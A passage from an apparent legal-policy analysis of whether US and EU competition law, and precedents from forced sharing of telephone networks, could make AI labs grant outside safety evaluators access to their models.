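- how direct the harm was, and whether someone else suffered it more directly
- how speculative the damages are
- whether several plaintiffs could claim for the same loss, or a court would have to divide the damages among them.

The union lost even though it had alleged both causation and intent. It was "neither a consumer nor a competitor" in the market it complained about, and the contractors who had lost work could sue for themselves. Most outside safety researchers are in the same position. If a lab has harmed competition, its customers and rivals are the more natural plaintiffs.

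A year earlier, in *Blue Shield of Virginia v. McCready* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court had been more generous to the plaintiff. Carol McCready's health plan paid for psychotherapy from psychiatrists but covered psychologists only if they billed through a physician. She alleged that the plan and a psychiatrists' society were conspiring to shut psychologists out. The Court ruled five to four that she could sue, even though psychologists were the targets. The alleged boycott worked by refusing to reimburse patients, so the Court found her loss "inextricably intertwined" with the harm to psychologists.

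An evaluator could argue that its position is like McCready's. If a lab blocked outside tests to stop a safer rival from winning customers, the refusal would be the means of harming the rival. But McCready was a consumer of therapy, and her loss could be calculated "to the penny" from her bills. The evaluator would have to prove the lab's scheme and show a comparable loss of its own.

Even the intended victim of a conspiracy may be unable to sue, as the Sixth Circuit's *Academy of Allergy & Asthma in Primary Care v. Amerigroup Tennessee, Inc.* (2025) shows. United Allergy supplied family doctors in Tennessee with technicians and materials to test for and treat allergies. It alleged that insurers and the state's dominant group of allergy specialists had conspired to drive it out, partly by refusing to pay doctors who used its services. One insurer had allegedly estimated that it could recover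 about $6 million if it "flushed" the company out of the state. The court assumed that the defendants had broken the law but still ruled against United Allergy, because the insurers had harmed the doctors directly and the company only through the doctors.

This could matter if a lab blocked an evaluator through its customers, for example by forbidding them to let the evaluator test a model through their accounts. The customers might then be able to sue when the evaluator could not. The ruling would not affect an evaluator that a lab refuses directly. The Sixth Circuit covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, so its ruling does not bind courts in California. The Supreme Court may take the case. On 5 October 2026 it asked for the federal government's opinion on it, according to Law360's *Justices Want SG's View On 3 Antitrust Cases*.

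### Injunctions and government lawsuits

An evaluator wants access more than money, so it would ask for an injunction, a court order requiring the lab to do or stop doing something. In *Cargill, Inc. v. Monfort of Colorado, Inc.* (1986), the country's fifth-largest beef packer tried to block a merger between the second- and third-largest because it feared that the merged company's price cuts would reduce its own profits. The Supreme Court held that a private plaintiff must show a threat of antitrust injury to get an injunction, and that losing profits to tougher price competition does not count.

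The evaluator would still find it easier to sue for an injunction than for damages. The damages statute covers only harm to the plaintiff's "business or property", while the injunction statute has no such limit. The Court also thought some of the other factors irrelevant to injunctions, because there is no risk of several plaintiffs collecting money for the same loss, and "one injunction is as effective as 100". A plaintiff that substantially wins can also recover its legal fees, which would matter to a small non-profit.

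Courts disagree on how far this relaxation goes. In January 2026, the Sixth Circuit declined to rehear the allergy case. One judge objected that the earlier ruling barred even an injunction, a position other appeals courts had rejected.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can sue to stop an antitrust violation even if they are not customers or competitors. They also do not have to prove antitrust injury, because that requirement comes from the provisions that let private parties sue. A government suit would therefore avoid the evaluator's standing problem, but the agency would still have to prove the violation, including the lab's monopoly power in a monopolisation case. An evaluator also cannot force an agency to sue. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that the White House preferred the industry to find ways to police itself.

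### Commercial firms, non-profits and academics

Some evaluators are much better placed to claim damages than others. Many companies evaluate AI systems for paying clients. Curi's example is Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor. A firm like that could point to a contract it lost because a lab refused it access. METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, so if refused access it loses the chance to investigate and publish, but may not lose any income.

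Non-profit status does not itself prevent a lawsuit. A non-profit that charges for its tests has a business that a lab can damage, and one that has to buy a more expensive substitute has lost money. The Supreme Court noted in *McCready* that "property" includes a consumer's money, although the damages provision "plainly focuses on tangible economic injury". An academic who cannot finish a paper would struggle to meet that standard. Even a cancelled grant might be too indirect a loss.

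For METR or an academic, an injunction is a more realistic aim than damages. Commercial evaluators have stronger claims for damages but less reason to sue, because they could lose the lab's future business. Accenture's billion-dollar arrangement with Anthropic shows how much a firm could put at risk.

### Does a lab compete with outside evaluators?

An evaluator would have a more conventional antitrust claim if the lab were its competitor. The evaluator could argue that there is a market for assessments of the lab's models and that the lab competes in it through its own testing. By refusing access, the lab would be using its control of the model to keep other evaluators out of that market. This would exclude a competitor and leave buyers with less choice, which is the usual injury in antitrust cases.

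The best precedent is *Eastman Kodak*, the 1992 case in which independent repair firms sued over copier parts. Kodak argued that it could not exploit its repair customers because they would buy another brand of copier. The Supreme Court replied that buyers may not know in advance what repairs will cost over a machine's life, and that once they find out, replacing the machine is expensive. A single brand's parts and repairs could therefore be markets of their own. The repair firms later won at trial, and the court ordered Kodak to sell them parts for ten years. The Ninth Circuit upheld most of that order in 1997, so a plaintiff who won on this theory could get access as well as damages.

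Courts have since made single-brand markets harder to prove. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple over its app store. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit held that a plaintiff relying on *Kodak* must show that customers generally did not know about the restriction when they bought the product, that they had difficulty working out the product's lifetime cost, and that switching is expensive. Epic lost on this point because it had not shown that iPhone buyers were unaware of Apple's restrictions.

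An evaluator would need similar evidence about the lab's customers. A bank that has built its software around one model might be locked in, and might pay for an independent test before relying on the model further. The evaluator would have to show that such customers did not expect the lab to restrict outside testing, and that the lab's own reports, government tests and public benchmarks were poor substitutes for an independent test. The lab could answer that testing its model is part of making it, as crash tests are part of making a car. Labs also usually publish their safety assessments for free, while Kodak charged its customers for repairs.

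A more basic weakness of the test case is that it concerns an unreleased model, which has no outside customers to be locked in. The *Kodak* argument fits a released model better, for instance if a bank already used a model and the lab refused to let the bank's chosen evaluator test that version with its safeguards minimised. The best plaintiff would be a commercial evaluator hired by the bank. METR could argue that it competes with the lab in informing the public, but a court might doubt that this is a market if neither charges for its reports.

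### Safety groups as customers

Groups that need to use a model can describe themselves more simply, as customers the lab will not supply. An organisation that wants to use a model to write code for its safety experiments is a buyer, and Congress was especially concerned with protecting buyers when it passed the Sherman Act. If the organisation has to pay more for a weaker model, it has lost money. A non-profit or a university could make this claim as easily as a company.

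As with any refusal to deal, it is hard to prove that the lab has monopoly power and that turning the customer away helped the lab keep or extend that power. The customer's loss must also result from the violation. A group that pays an inflated price because a monopolist has driven out its rivals has a good claim, but a group that the lab rejects over possible misuse of the model probably does not.

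A refusal would look more anticompetitive if, for example, a dominant lab sold its own safety-monitoring software and cut off a group developing a competing product, or if the lab refused to supply anyone who also used a rival's model. In the second case, the customer would resemble McCready, because the lab would be punishing customers to harm a competitor.

Even then, a court would probably order the lab to sell the group only what it already sells to others, and the group might recover three times its extra costs. That could help researchers who have lost their accounts, but it would not give the evaluator in the test case an unreleased model or a version with fewer safeguards than ordinary customers get.

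### What if several labs shut an evaluator out?

A group boycott claim does not require a single monopolist. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court can consider the combined market power of the firms that agreed. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of the business market. If they agreed to refuse access to an evaluator, they would struggle to argue that the evaluator had plenty of alternatives.

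Courts condemn some boycotts without examining their effects on the market. In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), makers of original dress designs and textiles had agreed not to supply shops that also sold copies, and the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's order against them. The Court was more cautious in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), where a buying cooperative had expelled an office-supplies shop without a hearing. It identified three signs that a boycott deserves automatic condemnation: the boycott cuts off something the victim needs to compete, the boycotters dominate the market, and they have no plausible argument that their conduct makes the market more efficient or competitive. Courts judge other boycotts under the "rule of reason", which weighs the agreement's actual effect on competition.

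The case closest to the evaluator's involved NSS Labs, a company that tested antivirus and similar security software. It sold reports comparing competing products and also ran private tests for the companies that made them. In 2018 it sued the security companies Symantec and ESET, along with the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body in which such companies outvoted the testers. AMTSO had adopted a standard that required testers to disclose their test plans to the software makers in advance. NSS said this let companies prepare for the test and gave buyers a false impression of security. It also alleged that the companies had agreed to boycott testers who would not follow the standard, and that their licences barred customers from letting anyone use their copies for comparative tests.

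In *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims but allowed NSS to amend them. Some of the defects were basic. NSS had not alleged that ESET attended the meeting where the conspiracy supposedly began, and ESET had voted against the standard. NSS had proposed markets for security products and for testing them, but had not identified substitutes for either or shown that the defendants had power in those markets. The judge could not tell whether Symantec and ESET made up "1% or 100%" of the software makers that were potential customers. NSS said it had lost revenue but had not connected that loss to any harm to competition.

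The defendants also pointed out that NSS did not compete with any of them. NSS answered that the Supreme Court had once automatically condemned a boycott by lawyers who refused to represent poor defendants until the government paid them more. The judge thought that case different because it amounted to price-fixing. She also noted that the standard was voluntary and included a plausible reason for its rules, that communication between testers and software makers would make testing fairer. She therefore ruled out automatic condemnation on the claims as NSS had presented them.

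The Justice Department gave NSS some help by warning the court not to read too broadly a law that keeps standards bodies' conduct from being treated as automatically illegal. The judge agreed that there might be factual questions about whether AMTSO qualified, but she dismissed the claims on other grounds. NSS filed an amended complaint in October 2019. According to Wilson Sonsini (2019), the law firm that defended Symantec, the defendants moved to dismiss that complaint too, and NSS dropped the case in December. NSS Labs (2019) said it did so without prejudice, which left it free to sue again. The court therefore never decided whether a better-supported complaint would have succeeded.

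A plaintiff has an easier time if it competes with one of the alleged boycotters. PharmacyChecker, whose business concerned online pharmacies, sued its competitor LegitScript over an alleged group boycott. In the Ninth Circuit case *PharmacyChecker.com LLC v. LegitScript LLC*, LegitScript argued that PharmacyChecker had no right to sue because its business helped people break the law. Mealey's *Online Service Seeks Supreme Court Review Of Standing Ruling In Antitrust Suit* (2025) reports that the appeals court refused to end the case on that ground. An AI evaluator might also do better if it could show that a rival evaluator had joined the labs in excluding it.

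In the test case, the evaluator would first need evidence of an agreement among the labs. Several labs might refuse access in the same month without conspiring, because each feared leaks. Emails or meeting notes showing that they had settled on a common response would be much stronger evidence. The labs have some reason to coordinate, since a White House official told Curi that the leading companies "need to come to a consensus on what they want". If they jointly approved a list of evaluators, or all refused anyone who would not accept the same limits on publication, they would be setting the rules for their own examiners, as NSS accused the antivirus companies of doing.

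The evaluator's case would be stronger than NSS's if the labs controlled most of the market and their rules were mandatory. The labs would probably say the rules protected secrets or kept dangerous models secure. Those reasons are plausible, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason, which would require the evaluator to prove harm to competition in a market for models or evaluations. A commercial evaluator could point to lost contracts and higher prices for buyers, while a non-profit could point to buyers getting worse information, which is harder to measure. The prospect of such suits also makes some labs nervous about cooperating on safety.

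If a commercial firm won, it could recover three times its lost profits. A non-profit with no lost income would have to rely on an injunction. A court could order the labs to abandon their agreement and stop punishing one another for breaking it, and one of them might then give the evaluator access. But the injunction would not normally require any lab to grant access, because each could still refuse on its own.

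## Would European competition law go further?

European competition law would go further than US law, but probably not far enough for the evaluator in the test case. European law can make a dominant company open a platform it built for outsiders to use, even if they could manage without it. That rule fits models a lab sells to the public, but an unreleased model is more like private equipment, which a company must share only in exceptional circumstances. Access orders are also meant to protect competition in a market, and most safety researchers don't compete in one.

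### The conditions for compulsory supply

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. As Zapata Sevilla explains in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, an authority has to define a market, show that the company can act independently of its competitors in that market, and identify an abuse. Four cases largely define when refusing to supply something is an abuse.

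The Irish publisher Magill wanted to print a weekly guide to all the television channels its readers could receive. Each broadcaster published its own listings and used copyright to stop Magill. In 1995 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled against the broadcasters, because viewers wanted a combined guide and nobody sold one.

In 1998, Oscar Bronner, the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper, lost his bid to use a much larger publisher's delivery network, the only nationwide one that brought papers to homes early in the morning. The Court held that the network was not indispensable because Bronner could sell his paper by post or in shops. His circulation was too small to support a second network, but the Court held that this was not enough to make the existing one indispensable.

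*IMS Health* (2004) concerned a map that divided Germany into 1,860 zones for reporting sales of medicines. Drug companies had grown used to the map, and a competitor of its owner wanted to use it. The Court said a competitor has no right to a licence if it only wants to duplicate the owner's product.

These three cases set a strict test. The input must be indispensable for competing, the refusal must be likely to eliminate competition in a downstream market (one for products that use the input), and the owner must have no objective justification for refusing. If intellectual property protects the input, the refusal must also block a new product. The EU's lower court relaxed these conditions in 2007, when it upheld an order that Microsoft give competitors the information they needed to make their server software work with Windows. The court held that a risk to effective competition was enough,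 even if some competitors survived, and it treated holding back technical development as similar to blocking a new product.

An evaluator would have a strong case on parts of the strict test, because nothing can replace the model it wants to study and an independent assessment is a new product that the lab cannot supply itself. The requirement concerning the downstream market would be harder to meet.

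European law also differs from US law on two points where *Trinko* and *linkLine* count against evaluators. According to Zapata Sevilla, a company in the EU cannot rely on the strict test if other rules already require it to give access, so an AI statute could make a competition claim easier instead of defeating it. The Court of Justice has held that a dominant firm's terms for supplying an input can be abusive even if the input is not indispensable. A dominant lab that admitted evaluators late or redacted heavily would therefore run some legal risk in Europe, but only if its terms harmed competition.

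### Android Auto

The Court of Justice further relaxed the indispensability requirement in February 2025, in a case about JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving electric car chargers. Enel, which manages more than 60% of Italy's charging stations, had launched the app and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto, the system that shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google replied that, apart from media and messaging apps, only apps for which it had built a special template could connect. It later also cited security concerns and the resources needed to build a new template. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

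According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025), Google's main defence was that drivers were increasingly using JuicePass without Android Auto, so the app did not need it. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not accept that this settled the matter. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), says that refusing access can be abusive even if the platform is not indispensable, if the company built the platform to let others use it and the connection would make their product more attractive. An authority still has to assess whether the refusal hindered competition.

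A company can justify refusing if no suitable template exists and building one would compromise the platform's security or be technically impossible. Otherwise it must build the template within a reasonable time. Depending on the circumstances, it may charge for this, and the price should take account of its actual costs and leave it an appropriate benefit. Italy's highest administrative court has since upheld the decision against Google, as Conventus Law reports in *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision*.

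### Public and internal models

The company's reason for building its infrastructure matters most. Luther's *ECJ facilitates enforcement of claims of app providers against dominant platforms* explains that strict conditions protect the incentive to build infrastructure for one's own use, and that a company needs less of that protection if it built the infrastructure for others to use.

A model sold through a public interface clearly falls under the Android Auto ruling, because the lab invites developers to connect their products to it and charges them for doing so. If a dominant lab cut off a customer such as Windsurf in Europe, it would need a better reason than a general right to choose its customers.

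An unreleased model is closer to Bronner's delivery network, especially if the lab built it to speed up its own research and never means to sell it. That is unfortunate for outside researchers, who may be most worried about those models. But many internal models are future products, and an evaluator could argue that a lab develops such a model for others to use from the start, so the launch date is irrelevant. The Court has not said when a platform under development counts as built for outsiders.

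The evaluator could also point to the access that labs already give to METR and Accenture. According to Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025), the Court reasoned that a company that already admits some third parties does not fundamentally change its business by admitting more. This reasoning helps the evaluator, but letting in six people under a confidentiality agreement is not much like opening a platform. If a court treated the two as equivalent, labs would have a reason to admit nobody, as they would under a US duty that applied only after voluntary access.

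The request for a model with minimal safeguards raises a separate problem, because ordinary customers never get that version and the lab did not build it for outsiders. The duty to create a template helps the evaluator here, because it means a dominant company may sometimes have to do technical work for an applicant. A lab might have to set up a secure way to test the model, and a non-profit might have to help pay for it. The lab would raise the same security objection as in a US court.

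All of this assumes that the lab is dominant. Zapata Sevilla thought in 2024 that the market was too new to tell. *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?* (Meyers and Bourreau, 2025) found strong competition and no compelling reason to expect one winner to take the whole market. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project but were not responsible for its conclusions. The threshold for dominance is lower in Europe than in the United States. European courts usually presume dominance at 50% of a market, and they upheld a finding of dominance against British Airways at just under 40%. A plaintiff might therefore have some chance against Anthropic, which has an estimated 40% of the business market, but British Airways' competitors were far smaller than OpenAI and Google are.

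### The WhatsApp order

The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, is already using Article 102 to open a platform to AI companies. Meta had changed WhatsApp's business terms to bar other companies from offering general-purpose AI assistants there, which left users with only Meta's own. In March 2026 Meta let competitors back in for a fee. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access during the investigation, for up to three years. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta said it would appeal and complained that some of the world's largest companies would get a paid product for free.

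The Commission's reasoning resembles the Court's in *Android Auto*. The Commission provisionally found that Meta had refused access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties", as Gazette.ie's *Meta's AI rivals must have WhatsApp access* reports. The full decision, published in October, rejects Meta's arguments that the assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

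The order may not survive. In *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, the law firm Steptoe thinks the final outcome will depend on whether access is indispensable for competing assistants or merely attractive. It also notes that when the Commission issued a temporary order against IMS Health, the owner of the German map, in 2001, a court suspended the order within months.

The case's speed is its most encouraging feature for an evaluator. The Commission acted about six months after opening its investigation, far sooner than the US courts did in *AliveCor*, though still too late for most pre-release tests. The order also covers only AI companies' access to another company's platform, not access to anyone's model.

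### Should the test be strict?

Zapata Sevilla expects conflicts over access to the models themselves. He thinks the most capable general-purpose models are becoming platforms that other companies build on, and that their owners may be tempted to shut those companies out and take over their markets. He does not want new regulation, because Article 102 already covers such conduct, but he wants authorities to order access only under a strict standard.

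His main reason is that a company will invest more in improving its model if it can use the model to enter new markets. He borrows an idea from the legal scholar Nicolas Petit, who argues that large technology companies hold monopolies in their core markets but compete fiercely to win new ones, and he sees AI as one of those new markets. He also doubts that a company's existing monopoly profits will always cover its investments in other markets. Microsoft's phones and Google's social network both failed, and a regulator who looks only at the successes will overestimate how much these companies can afford to share.

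He accepts that indispensability may be too strict a requirement for digital markets, so he would instead apply a strict test when assessing whether the refusal was justified. An authority would look for objective signs of intent, such as the sacrifice of profit in *Aspen Skiing*. It would find an abuse only if excluding competitors was the sole explanation for the refusal.

Inge Graef, another competition scholar, disagrees, arguing that a challenger is unlikely to replace a leading company protected by switching costs and network effects, so the law should favour competition among the businesses that depend on that company. Other supporters of easier access say that companies with access may innovate enough to outweigh any loss of investment by the owner, as the Commission did in the Microsoft case. Philipp Hacker and two colleagues would go further and extend EU platform regulation to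 guarantee access to general-purpose models.

The Court's ruling in *Android Auto*, six months after Zapata Sevilla's article, weakens part of his argument. The Court held that the need to preserve investment incentives does not justify applying the stricter indispensability condition to platforms built for outsiders. His argument is still strong for internal models, although, like the investment objection in US law, it is weaker against evaluators than against competitors. Even so, an evaluator's claim would almost always fail his test, since a lab could nearly always give a reason for refusing access other than excluding competitors, such as security or secrecy.

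### Researchers outside any market

Neither the strict test nor the relaxed one clearly covers someone who wants access in order to learn. The strict test is whether a refusal would eliminate competition downstream. The relaxed test, from *Android Auto*, is whether it would hinder competition in the market to which the applicant's product belongs. An academic who studies deception in AI models has no product in such a market.

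Under European competition law, a commercial evaluator could argue that a dominant lab distorts the market for AI assessments by admitting only a favoured consultancy. A developer of monitoring software could argue that connecting to the lab's public model would make the software more attractive. These claims are more promising than their US equivalents, but they would help a safety researcher only to the extent that the researcher runs a business.

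European competition law lets a wider range of parties sue than US law does. In 2019 the Court of Justice let an Austrian province seek compensation for the effects of a cartel of lift makers, although it neither bought nor sold lifts. The province had lent money for housing that the cartel had made more expensive. A non-profit evaluator might therefore avoid the antitrust-injury problem it would face in the United States. It could also complain to the Commission at little cost, though the Commission can choose which complaints to pursue. In either case, someone would still have to show that refusing access harmed competition.

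Article 102 also forbids dominant companies to impose unfair trading conditions on their customers. A researcher with a paid account could argue that a dominant lab's clause banning safety tests is unfair, without having to show that the clause excludes a competitor. This argument seems to be untested, and it would at best protect tests of models the lab already sells.

### The Digital Markets Act

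Article 102 cases are slow and uncertain, so in 2022 the EU passed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes fixed duties in advance, without requiring proof of dominance or harm in each case. It applies to "gatekeepers", large companies that the Commission designates because their services, such as search engines and operating systems, connect businesses with consumers.

Two duties in the EU's Digital Markets Act come close to the access an evaluator wants. A gatekeeper that controls an operating system must let outside developers connect, free of charge, to the same features that its own services use. Gatekeepers must also give business users the data those users generate on the platform, and give competing search engines anonymised search data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

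The Commission applied both kinds of duty to Google in July 2026. One decision covers data from Google Search. The other, summarised in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, sets out how Google must open 11 Android features to other companies' AI services. When the European Commission (2026) began the process in January, it wanted those companies to have access as effective as that of Google's own assistant, Gemini. *Keeping the Gate*, a legal commentary, finds that the final decision leaves Google with more control than the April draft did.

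AI companies are the ones gaining access here, as in the WhatsApp case. Zapata Sevilla points out that the DMA does not cover general-purpose models. It does cover virtual assistants, so a popular chatbot might qualify, but the Commission had apparently not designated one under the DMA by December 2026. It has designated ChatGPT under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. Germany has a similar regime for companies of "paramount significance" across markets. Like the DMA, it does not require dominance in a particular market, but Zapata Sevilla doubts that its fixed list of abuses would cover a refusal to open a model.

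Designating a chatbot would not help the evaluator much anyway. The duty to connect would let other companies link their products to the features the assistant controls, but it would not let anyone examine the underlying model, remove its safeguards or see an unreleased version.

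## What happened when telephone companies were forced to share their networks?

In the United States, forced sharing opened the market for telephone equipment and halved AT&T's share of the long-distance business in thirteen years. It did less for local service, where competitors had only 18% of the lines at the end of 2007. The sharing requirements came from three sources: a regulator's order on equipment, the 1982 antitrust decree that broke up AT&T's Bell System, and a later act of Congress on local networks.

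### Carterfone and the right to plug in

Until 1968, AT&T's terms of service barred customers from attaching any device the telephone company had not supplied. Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, made the Carterfone, a cradle that linked a telephone handset to a two-way radio so a caller could talk to someone out in the field. His company produced about 4,500 of them between 1959 and 1966, while the telephone companies warned customers that they could be penalized for using one. Carter brought an antitrust suit. The court first sent the question of whether the ban was reasonable to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, because of its technical expertise.

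AT&T defended its ban on outside devices by arguing that it could not take responsibility for the network unless it controlled every part of it, and that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968), the FCC found no adequate evidence that harmless devices had to be banned. An earlier court ruling had allowed customers to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". The FCC struck down the whole ban because an exception for the Carterfone alone would have left other manufacturers to bring their own cases. Telephone companies could still block harmful devices and set reasonable standards.

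According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, AT&T used that freedom to insist that competitors' telephones connect through protective couplers, which only AT&T supplied, and other companies complained that it was slow to supply them. The FCC made the couplers unnecessary in the 1970s by registering devices itself under rules called Part 68. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000) lists the four harms these rules were meant to prevent: electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to equipment, billing faults, and worse service for other people. Telephone companies had to connect any device that met the technical criteria for preventing these harms.

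Before Part 68, AT&T's manufacturing arm had made almost all the telephones in use. By 2000, customers could choose from many suppliers at very low prices, and could also buy modems and equipment for people with disabilities. But the rules lagged behind new technology, and the FCC had to waive some of them to let early broadband equipment connect.

The FCC's *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001) replaced about 130 pages of technical criteria with a few pages of principles. Industry standards bodies took over the technical details. Manufacturers could have a private body certify their equipment or declare for themselves that it complied. The FCC remained the last resort for disputes. A 2026 FCC filing still describes this arrangement.

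A law on AI access could follow the telephone rules by listing the harms that justify refusing an evaluator, such as theft of the model, and having an independent body certify evaluators whose security meets a published standard. A lab could then no longer reject a certified evaluator because it disliked the evaluator's last report. But a Carterfone connected to the edge of the network and gave its owner no view of the equipment inside, so the closest AI equivalent is a customer's right to run safety tests through the public interface.

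### Equal access after the Bell break-up

AT&T's local companies had to connect long-distance competitors such as MCI, but could charge them more than AT&T's own long-distance division. MCI's lawsuit produced the usual test for essential facilities. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974. The judge refused to dismiss the case partway through the trial, and AT&T settled in January 1982. It gave up its local companies two years later.

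The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) ordered the local companies to give every long-distance carrier access "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's. They had to start by September 1984, cover a third of their lines by September 1985, and by September 1986 offer equal access at every exchange where a carrier requested it. A company could seek an exemption for an old or small exchange, but it had to prove that the costs clearly outweighed the benefits. The decree also barred the local companies from the long-distance business, so they had no service of their own to favour.

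*Long Distance Market Shares* (Zolnierek, Rangos and Eisner, 1998) reports that AT&T's share of long-distance carriers' revenue fell from 90.1% in 1984 to 44.5% in 1997. Equal access covered more than 99% of lines, and over 600 companies had signed up their own long-distance customers by the end of 1996. AT&T's traffic still doubled because the market grew, but its competitors' traffic rose more than tenfold. Local telephone users, however, paid higher rates after the break-up and reported less satisfaction with the service.

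The decree also needed constant supervision. Harold Greene, the judge who had approved it, oversaw it until Congress replaced it in 1996. In *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (Greene, 1985), he had to decide whether AT&T should temporarily share a database so that other carriers could offer a sophisticated toll-free service. In 1990 he saw "substantial progress" on equal access but still had several disputes about it to resolve. In 1995 he was considering whether the local companies could offer mobile services across regional boundaries.

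That last request concerned the decree's limits on which businesses the local companies could enter. Rubin and Dezhbakhsh (1995), in *Costs of delay and rent-seeking under the modification of final judgment*, found that the Justice Department and the court eventually approved most requests to waive those limits. Even assuming every decision was correct, they estimated that the delays cost far more than the process was worth. Their criticism does not apply directly to the equal-access duty, but a judge supervising access to AI models would also face a stream of technical requests, with less time to answer each one.

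Equal access gave the judge a clear benchmark, the access AT&T received. The September open letter on embedded evaluators proposes a similar one, the access given to senior employees who do comparable work. That standard would be easier to keep up to date than a list of tools. However, the court could remove the local companies' reason to favour AT&T by separating them from it, while a lab would still have a strong reason to favour its own staff over outsiders who might criticise it.

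### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

The 1996 Act, the statute behind *Trinko*, extended sharing to the local networks themselves. The established local companies had to:

- connect their networks to competitors' networks
- lease out parts of their networks, called unbundled elements, at prices based on cost
- sell their retail services to competitors at a wholesale discount
- let competitors install equipment inside their buildings, which the 1982 decree had expressly not required.

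The companies first had to negotiate. If they had not agreed after 135 days, either side could ask the state's utility commission to arbitrate, and the commission had to finish within nine months of the original request. The FCC told the states to base lease prices on what an efficient network would cost to build with current technology, regardless of what the local company had spent. As an incentive, the Act let each Bell company sell long-distance service in any of its own states once the FCC agreed that it had opened its local network there. In New York, where Verizon won approval in December 1999, competitors' lines rose from 1.2 million to 2.8 million in a year, according to FCC figures.

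Competitors could enter the market by reselling the local company's service, leasing elements or building their own facilities, as the Congressional Research Service's *Local Telephone Competition* explains. The FCC's *Local Telephone Competition* (2008) shows how the mix changed:

| Date | Competitors' share of all lines | Lines leased together with switching | Competitors' lines over their own connections |
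|---|---|---|---|
| December 1999 | 4.3% | 0.5 million | 2.7 million |
| December 2001 | 10.3% | 5.8 million | 6.1 million |
| June 2004 | 17.8% | 17.1 million | 7.5 million |
| June 2005 | 19.1% | 14.6 million | 9.1 million |
| December 2007 | 18.1% | 5.5 million | 11.7 million |

Switching is the equipment that routes calls. A competitor that leased it along with the line to a customer's home needed very little equipment of its own. This kind of leasing drove most of the growth up to 2004, and it was what the established companies fought hardest in court.

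Settling what had to be shared took nine years. The Act told the FCC to consider whether competitors would be "impaired" without a given element. The Supreme Court threw out the FCC's first list of seven elements in 1999 because the FCC had not taken that limit seriously enough. The Court upheld the pricing method in 2002, but a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the second list that year and much of the third in 2004. The FCC then ended the duty to lease switching for ordinary customers, and gave competitors a year from March 2005 to move their existing customers off it.

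The number of lines leased with switching fell by two-thirds between June 2004 and December 2007. Some of those customers went back to the established companies only because Bell companies bought AT&T and MCI, which had both leased many lines, and the FCC then counted those lines as the buyers' own. Other competitors kept leasing under commercial agreements. The 19.1% peak is slightly misleading because June 2005 was the first time the FCC required small carriers to report.

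### Did sharing discourage investment?

Economists disagreed about whether the 1996 Act made companies build less. Jerry Hausman and Robert Pindyck, both at MIT, argued that the pricing rule let competitors avoid risk. A local company that built a new line bore the cost if demand disappointed, while a competitor could lease the line only for as long as it was useful. The lease price included no charge for that option. A competitor that can lease cheaply also has less reason to build. Robert Crandall and two colleagues found in 2004 that competitors relied more on their own lines, relative to leased ones, in states where leasing was more expensive.

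Supporters of sharing replied that a newcomer could win customers on leased lines first and build its own network later, and that competition would push the established companies to invest as well. Robert Willig and colleagues found that the established companies invested more where lease prices were lower. AT&T, which wanted to lease lines cheaply, submitted that study to the FCC. The Supreme Court was also unconvinced that the rule had stopped investment, noting in 2002 that new competitors had spent about $55 billion on facilities in four years. But they spent it during the telecoms boom, and many soon went bankrupt.

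The FCC's figures give little support to the idea that leasing lines led competitors to build their own. Competitors' own lines more than quadrupled between 1999 and 2007, but most of the increase came from cable companies, which already had wires into people's homes. Excluding cable, the total rose only from about 2.4 million to 3.3 million, although mergers make that comparison rough. Meanwhile, mobile subscriptions reached 249 million, and the established companies lost 51 million lines while their wireline competitors gained only about 21 million. Some of the strongest competition therefore came from companies that did not need to share the old network's lines.

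### How far the comparison holds

Access worked best where outsiders connected to the network at a standard point and someone other than the network's owner settled disputes. That point was a telephone jack for equipment and, for long distance, a connection that had to match AT&T's. Leasing parts of the network caused more trouble because the companies disagreed about which parts had to be available.

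A model's public interface is fairly standard, so a test written for one model often works on the next with small changes. White-box access is much less standard, and the tools for examining a model's internal workings may need rebuilding when its design changes. Frontier models change every few months. If a regulator listed the required tools one by one, it could repeat the FCC's nine-year argument, and each item could be out of date before a court ruled on it.

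Even the Act's nine-month limit on arbitration would be too long for a test before release. But the Act also let a new carrier adopt terms that the local company had already agreed with someone else, so it did not always have to negotiate its own. A similar rule could speed up access to AI systems. If a lab refused an evaluator whose security was as good as METR's, the evaluator could claim the terms the lab had given METR.

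Researchers also differ from carriers, which paid for access and had customers to win, so years of litigation were worth the cost. A non-profit evaluator lacks the revenue and lawyers to litigate for that long. A fair price could largely settle a local telephone company's worry about losing business to competitors, but it would hardly ease an AI lab's worry about bad publicity.

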